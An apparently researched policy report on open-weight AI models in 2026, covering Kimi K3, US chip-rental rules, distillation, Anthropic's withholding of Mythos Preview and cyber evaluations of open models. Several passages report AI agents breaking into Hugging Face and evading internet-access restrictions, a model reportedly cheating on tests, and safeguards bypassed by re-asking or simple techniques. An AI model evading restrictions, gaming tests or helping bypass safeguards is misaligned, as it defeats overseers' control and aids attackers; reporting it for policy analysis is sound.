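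Outsiders can also make a released model faster. On the day of K3's release, the company Inferact published a small add-on model that guesses the next few tokens, which K3 then checks together. On 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, the add-on raised vLLM's speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370. An independent programmer rewrote one of Moonshot's routines to run better on H100s, and the vLLM team tested the changes within a day and added them to its own version.

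A safety test before release therefore measures the minimum a model will be able to do. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, for example, it could use only the fine-tuning methods known at the time.

K3 may have less room for improvement than V3 did, because Moonshot has already trained it to reason. Further training would also be expensive. Fine-tuning all of K3's weights at once would take 22 terabytes of memory, as much as about 280 H100s have, if it needed the same 8 bytes or so per parameter as Llama 3.1 405B. Another round of training as long as R1's would take about 410,000 chip-hours, or roughly $800,000 at DeepSeek's rental price, if chip-hours increased in proportion to the parameters in use. Methods that train only a small set of additional weights, as Alpaca-LoRA did, would cost less.

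### What a rebuilder gains from K3

Someone who just wants to run an advanced model needs only the download and either a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips or an account with a cloud company.

K3 also makes much retraining unnecessary. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's previous generation, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about 4 million H100-hours, or $12 million at Karpathy's rental rate. K3 is much larger and probably took a good deal more compute. A rebuilder who is satisfied with K3 saves this money, plus the cost of failed experiments and the staff to run them. One who needs frontier mathematics or hacking ability, or the level of a newer closed model, still has to train a better model.

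The weights also help somewhat with developing new models. A developer can start from K3 instead of from nothing, or distil a private copy without the risk that Moonshot cuts off access. K3 can also do part of the research. Moonshot says that late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well one model can train another, K3 scored 36.6 in Moonshot's tests, compared with 41.4 for Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

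K3 is less useful to a developer who wants to go beyond the frontier, because large experiments need far more than the two or three servers required to run it.

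## The US computing rule of November 2026: what published knowledge does not supply

Moonshot needed far more than two or three servers to develop K3. It rents chips to train its models and prefers providers outside China, according to a Reuters source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development. In November 2026 the US government restricted this kind of rental. Chinese developers can still read every published paper and download every published model, so the restriction tests whether those papers and models are enough for them to keep up without the chips.

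### What the rule restricts

The United States has required export licences to ship H100s to China since 2022. A 2023 rule also covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting out time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of advanced chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

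The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Anyone who supplies advanced US chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a certain amount of computing power. The same applies to access by companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

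The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832, and 758 H100s would exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed it.

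Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes the supplier knows that the centre serves Chinese companies, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad, because an operator that starts selling this much computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence too. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

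BIS decides each licence application individually, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. It separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule removes an earlier US control on exporting model weights, which was part of a set of regulations the government had never enforced.

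The legal basis is unsettled. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule always covered a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both the advice and BIS's support for the bill.

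### What 750 chips can train

The time a training run takes is

training time = training compute / (number of chips × usable FLOP per second per chip).

With 750 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 usable operations a second, the whole cluster does 3 × 10^17. The estimates of training compute from earlier cases then give these times:

| Training run | Compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 × 10^20 FLOP | 50 minutes |
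| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months |
| A run slightly larger than V3 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 months |
| A run a fifth the size of Grok 4's | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 53 years |

The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers could be up to twice as fast. The calculation also assumes that all the chips work continuously on a single run without breaking down. It leaves out the experiments that come before a run, which a developer with only 750 chips would also need time for.

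No figure for K3's training compute has been published, but it can be roughly estimated. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as V3, so training it on the same amount of text would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take 750 H100s about a year. Moonshot may well have used more text, which would take those chips longer.

With 750 chips and a model someone else has already trained, a developer could repeat all of R1's additional training in just over a week, or run about 30 copies of K3 at 24 chips each. The threshold therefore mostly affects companies that want to train large models from scratch or serve a great many users.

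Like any fixed cap on computing, the threshold will allow more capable models as methods improve. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in three years 750 chips could match the results of today's 10^26 FLOP run in less than five months, but competitors would have better models by then.

### Who has the chips

A company would need about 16,000 H100s to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months. That is about a thousandth of the world's stock, which Epoch AI put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. But a few countries and companies control much of that stock.

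In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of their combined computing power, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. Private companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. The largest machine, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips. The researchers estimated that they had found only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the national shares are uncertain, and secretive owners are probably underrepresented.

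National shares also count chips by location, even when their users are in another country. A cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts as Malaysian. The share of computing available to China before the rule was therefore larger than the share located there.

The differences between companies are just as large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 11% of the world's stock and more than 2,000 times the rule's threshold. If OpenAI could use all of them for one run, 10^26 FLOP would take less than two days, but it uses many of them to serve customers and run experiments. A small AI company in a country without large data centres can read the same papers as OpenAI, but it has to rent its computing power.

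### What Reuters' sources say

Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, according to two anonymous sources cited by The Business Times. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about as many as K3. Z.ai had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but one of the sources said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

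Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to one person who knows its operations, the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Chips available in China could not make up the difference. The same person estimated that the next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

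Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. The report came out about a week after the rule took effect, and several of its claims come from a single person. People inside a company also have reason to blame a delay on foreign restrictions, which are less embarrassing than technical problems.

The rule can hardly have caused GLM-5.5's delay so far, because the model was already behind schedule when the rule began and existing providers had until February to get a licence. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation. The sources' claims about the rule itself are forecasts, and Moonshot's applies only if access is lost completely, which may not happen.

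Some reports suggest that the rule had an immediate effect on the supply of chips. The Business Times cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. It also cites a report in The Information that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid for each H100, $150 million would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year, more than seven times the threshold. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in the region since the rule.

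Doubling the interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag, but by less than double. Suppose each new model is four months behind the best closed model when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. With a release every 12 months, it peaks at 16 months and averages ten. This assumes each model is as close to the frontier on its release date as before, which is optimistic for a company that has lost many of its chips.

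On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, better design can make up for some of the missing chips, though Z.ai still wanted to train the larger model.

### Dependence on other companies' models

The other reported cause of delay is that American companies have made their models harder to distil. Chinese developers can get training examples from a closed American model only while they have access to it. Published papers supply neither this access nor chips.

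NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, another Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it repeatedly.

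The American companies describe collection on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot collected more than 3.4 million of these, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly from data in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior employees. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges.

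These figures come from one competitor, and they don't show how many of the exchanges were used to train a model. But they are large enough to matter, since DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models, with good results.

A US official told Reuters that the government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

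If the defences have slowed both companies, as Reuters' sources say, then some of the companies' progress came from distillation. Moonshot can partly make up for the loss. One source said that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because getting data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become so difficult. A single company's defences therefore achieve little if another company sells access to a comparable model. Moonshot can also learn from published models, but its own K3 was already the strongest of these in July, so it had little to gain from the others.

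### What could loosen the limit

**Chinese chips.** Moonshot plans to ask Chinese manufacturers about using their processors for training, and DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as an H100. A cluster of about 32,000 could therefore do a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months if the software used them as efficiently as H100s. That is a large order, but not an impossible one for China's industry. Nvidia's chips are improving too, however, and its Rubin R200 is 17 to 25 times as fast as the Ascend with 4-bit numbers, depending on the kind of work.

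The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Even 10,000 H100s in one place could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, though many of the smuggled chips probably went to scattered buyers. The new licences for the five countries are meant to make such diversion harder.

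**Rented capacity.** Moonshot has looked for more computing power in Europe. The rule applies there too, but BIS could grant a licence. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, not to each Chinese customer, so a company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. That would be useful for experiments or for running models. Surprisingly, the text of the rule doesn't cover renting a chip in an American data centre to a Chinese company because, as The National Law Review points out, the chip has never been exported.

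**Training across many sites.** Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, so developers put them close together. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could train a small language model while communicating 500 times less. The company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, around a fiftieth of what V3 needed. BIS anticipated this by counting data centres that share work over a network as one, even if they are far apart. Enforcement would be harder, because each supplier sees only its own customers and would have to discover that a Chinese company was combining several data centres.

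The rule can have an effect without stopping all of these. Each one takes money or time, and a developer trying to keep up with the frontier is short of both. A government trying to reach a fixed level of capability, with no competitor to overtake, could accept the delay.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In an older case, people had the published knowledge but lacked the material. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether a country could design one without secret information. It hired two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and later Robert Selden. None of them had worked on weapons, and they could use only public literature.

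The laboratory let the participants describe any experiment they wanted to run, and its weapons experts told them what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design for a plutonium bomb. They later said the laboratory had told them the bomb would have worked.

Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then, and nine have them today, although physics textbooks have been available to the rest throughout. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors concentrate on those. Politics mattered too, since several countries that could have built a bomb decided not to. Still, the experiment is a good reason to doubt that public knowledge makes a capability universal.

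Training a frontier model from published papers resembles this in some ways. Someone attempting it has much of the design but lacks the expensive physical input, which is concentrated in a few places. But chips are a much weaker bottleneck than plutonium. Factories make millions of them a year for ordinary customers, and a user can rent them from another country. Chips can also be reused for many training runs. And while a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

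The comparison fails altogether for open-weight models. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden produced only a design, and a country that stole it would still have had to make the plutonium and build the bomb. A weights file is a finished product, and K3 fits on about 20 H100s, less than 3% of the number at which the new rule begins to apply.

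## Claude Mythos Preview: how much time withholding a model buys

Anyone with a few servers can run a published model, so a developer that considers a capability dangerous has to act before release. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected defenders. Between four and five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of this ability.

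### What Anthropic withheld

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software misbehave, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to acquire the same ability, which would make serious attacks much easier, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

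Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members used the model to look for flaws in important software. It also published a 244-page description of the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a document without also selling the model. OpenAI had hidden o1's method but sold access to it. Anthropic withheld public access too, so neither hackers nor competitors who wanted to collect the model's answers for distillation could simply open an account.

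Anthropic also wanted time to improve its own safeguards. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class at scale. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try on a less risky model. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that Anthropic had still not made the model generally available.

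Many defenders were not trusted partners either, and on Commey's assumptions those with few resources find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated attackers do.

Anthropic's decision could also achieve little if a competitor sold a similar model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month and became the second model to complete one of the British government's simulated cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But OpenAI also restricts the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Organisations must register with either company before using them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both companies could also watch for misuse, so the date of a competitor's release mattered less than the date when somebody would publish comparable weights.

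### The gap in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023, tried to estimate that date. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill. A technically trained person with little knowledge of security could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Most models attempted it ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

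| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | simulated network | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

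A test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports the lower figure. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

AISI considers the simulated-network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. When a model gets stuck, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

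Built-in refusals hardly affected the results, because V4-Pro declined tasks only occasionally and AISI got around this by asking again a few times. The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who can make do with the weaker model can try about 45 times as often for the same money.

AISI warns that the study's result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro resembled all came out before then.

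### Kimi K3 falls short, GLM-5.3 comes close

In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together just before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

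In the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. The institutes call the assessment preliminary, and their overall score for K3 is based on ExploitBench alone.

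GLM-5.3 followed less than a month later. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3. Its weights take up 160 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits each, so three H100s could hold them.

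When Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of them. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the models Anthropic had been preparing for "have now arrived".

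Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but other testers also found a large improvement. CAISI's assessment of 17 September ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 attack scenarios, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), but that was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

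None of these results shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview in every area. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months comes from an index that combines several cyber tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Six to seven months before the weights came out was late January to late February, when Mythos Preview was not yet public. Counting back from October instead gives March or April, which could include its release. The index is therefore consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview or trailing it by a couple of months.

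A model that matched Mythos Preview would still have been behind the frontier. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or about 14%, while the best closed models in the July test of K3 succeeded on almost half of the same 41 vulnerabilities. The size of this gap is uncertain because Anthropic and the two institutes may have set up the test differently.

On the comparison most favourable to GLM-5.3, the interval was between four and five months, slightly shorter than one official had expected. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June AISI's Andrew Strait put open models five to seven months behind the leading systems. Counted from April, that lag would have put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between September and November. On Barry's broader index, open models may not have matched Mythos Preview yet.

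The next open-weight models may not continue the trend, because some Chinese developers have also started to withhold abilities or weights. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and Tencent did the same with its Hy4 model. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. A lag measured on these models would partly reflect those decisions.

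### What defenders did with the time

By September, Glasswing's members had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is good evidence that defenders used the time, but weaker evidence of how much safer they became, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. The figure also comes from Anthropic and includes no estimate of how many flaws the members would have found without the model.

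Slow repairs matter more once attackers have a capable model. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. According to Kumari, this cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anyone who has not installed the repair for a known flaw is therefore exposed to attackers with very few resources, even if defenders have found many new flaws.

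GLM-5.3's safeguards add little protection. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused much less and could still do most ordinary tasks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

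Withholding Mythos Preview delayed attackers' access to a more powerful tool, but they were already using weaker ones and could continue to. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

Z.ai did the same on a much smaller scale, delaying publication of the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model and it warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Two weeks is enough to fix some of the flaws that testing finds, but it is short for a hospital or a power company that updates its machines a few times a year.

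At the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, Commey's formula gives a sophisticated adversary about a 67% chance of still lacking a substitute for Mythos Preview after five months. But the formula assumes that adversaries find substitutes one by one. GLM-5.3 became available to all of them on the same day, so the chance fell to zero that day for any adversary satisfied with its abilities.

### Pausing development

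Anthropic could keep working on better models while withholding Mythos Preview, whereas a developer that pauses training gives up some of its own progress.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Both pauses were meant to fix its own security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for more time than that, "an extra year or two".

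The United States may not have a lead of a year or two. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company catches up. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. If these estimates are right, Amodei's extra time would require China's cooperation, though perhaps not every country's. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly for decades, and concludes that all countries have to take part.

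People who doubt that restraint works start from the same short lead. MIRI's treaty cites Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. If every company reasons this way, they all keep going. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi complains that people respond to every strong Chinese model by arguing that AI can no longer be contained and American companies should drop their precautions.

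Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American open-weight releases probably could not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models, which already made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't build a frontier model, so they will build on whichever open one they can get. The country that supplies it gains income and influence over technical standards.

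That is a reason to expect a loss of users and influence, which can happen even if the best American model is far ahead. The article also accepts that export controls "may buy time", but says they can't decide who leads. Someone who wants time to repair software could agree with all of this and still favour withholding a model like Mythos Preview.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

MIRI's six-month figure roughly matches China's current lag, and it rests on the assumption that a follower keeps its pace when the leader stops. A simple, purely illustrative model shows how much the figure depends on that assumption.

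Suppose a follower is *L* months behind and has been advancing as fast as the leader. If its pace does not depend on the leader, it catches up in *L* months. Now suppose that a share *d* of its pace comes from the leader's papers, models and outputs, and that this share disappears when the leader stops. The follower continues at 1 − *d* times its old pace and catches up after

T = L / (1 − d) months.

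With *L* = 6 and *d* = 0, the follower needs 6 months. With *d* = 0.5, it needs 6 / 0.5 = 12.

Nobody has measured *d*. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story", and notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is one observer's judgement of one model, and it covers only distillation, whereas *d* includes everything a follower learns from the leader.

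The formula probably exaggerates the effect of a high *d*, because copying would not stop when the pause began. A follower could still read old papers and study models it had already downloaded. It could also keep distilling the leader's existing models if the leader still sold access to them. Gan's simulation allows for this continued copying. Its numbers imply an 80% share, and at that share the follower would take 30 months to catch up under the formula, compared with 12 in the simulation.

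A pause by one company may hardly reduce *d*, because a follower can switch to distilling another company's models, as Moonshot reportedly did. The follower would lose much of this help only if most of the leading companies paused together.

Restraint can be worthwhile even if the leader loses its lead. Suppose a dangerous capability is three months of progress beyond the leader's current position. Without a pause, the leader reaches it in three months. If the leader stops for good, the follower has to cover its six months of lag and then another three, which takes nine months with *d* = 0 and 18 with *d* = 0.5. The capability therefore arrives 6 or 15 months later than it would without a pause, but the follower reaches it first. A government that mainly fears its rival would consider this a failure, but the delay gives more time to prepare if the government fears the capability in anyone's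 hands.

A short pause gives up much less of the lead. In this model, a leader that stops for two months and then resumes loses at most two months of its six-month lead, and only one month if *d* is 0.5. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would shorten its lead over such a follower by at most two weeks, though its American competitors could also use the time.

A developer that withholds a finished model can delay a danger without giving up its lead, because it keeps working. Withholding also leaves followers less to copy. It is unclear how much this slowed Z.ai, which had no public access to Mythos Preview and still came close to it on ExploitBench in under five months. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models on sale. Anthropic had also told the public that a language model could do this work, as OpenAI had with o1.

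## US and Chinese export rules: future releases controlled, past ones exempt

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, but a government can require every developer under its jurisdiction to withhold a model. Since 2025, both the United States and China have drawn up rules on who may receive advanced weights. Neither country tried to control weights that were already public. The American rules also do not cover future open-weight releases, while a Chinese draft of October 2026 would require a licence for the most advanced ones.

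### The first American control on weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the risk from open weights did not justify government restrictions, according to Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов*.

In its chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA warned that published weights could undercut US chip controls, because a country that downloads a good model can spend less on hardware. Chinese labs had already copied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own, with similar performance. But NTIA acknowledged that nobody knew how much American models added to what other countries could do by themselves. If the US restricted open weights, foreign users might adopt another country's models. A government that banned open weights while others allowed them would also have to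 block the foreign websites that hosted them.

At the time, many American open-weight models were better than most closed models from other countries, so a US restriction would have covered much of the best public technology. By July 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Chinese, and the same restriction would not have covered it.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also added what BIS described as a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Exporters use the control's classification number, ECCN 4E091, to find out which licence requirements apply. Its threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The rule excluded models with public weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox*,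 a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this left most open-source development outside the export controls.

American export law mostly does not apply to information that its owner has published, and the exclusion follows that principle. A licence requirement can't keep something from particular buyers if they can download it. But the principle also covers the act of publishing, so under the rule a company could have posted a controlled model for everyone without the licence it would have needed to send the same model to one customer in China.

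The control on weights never had a practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the whole rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS also told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The computing rule of November 2026 removed the control, as Holland & Knight noted.

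### Two models switched off in a day

The US government found another way to control closed models in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

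The government's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other companies' models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. It also argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases, since no company can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass.

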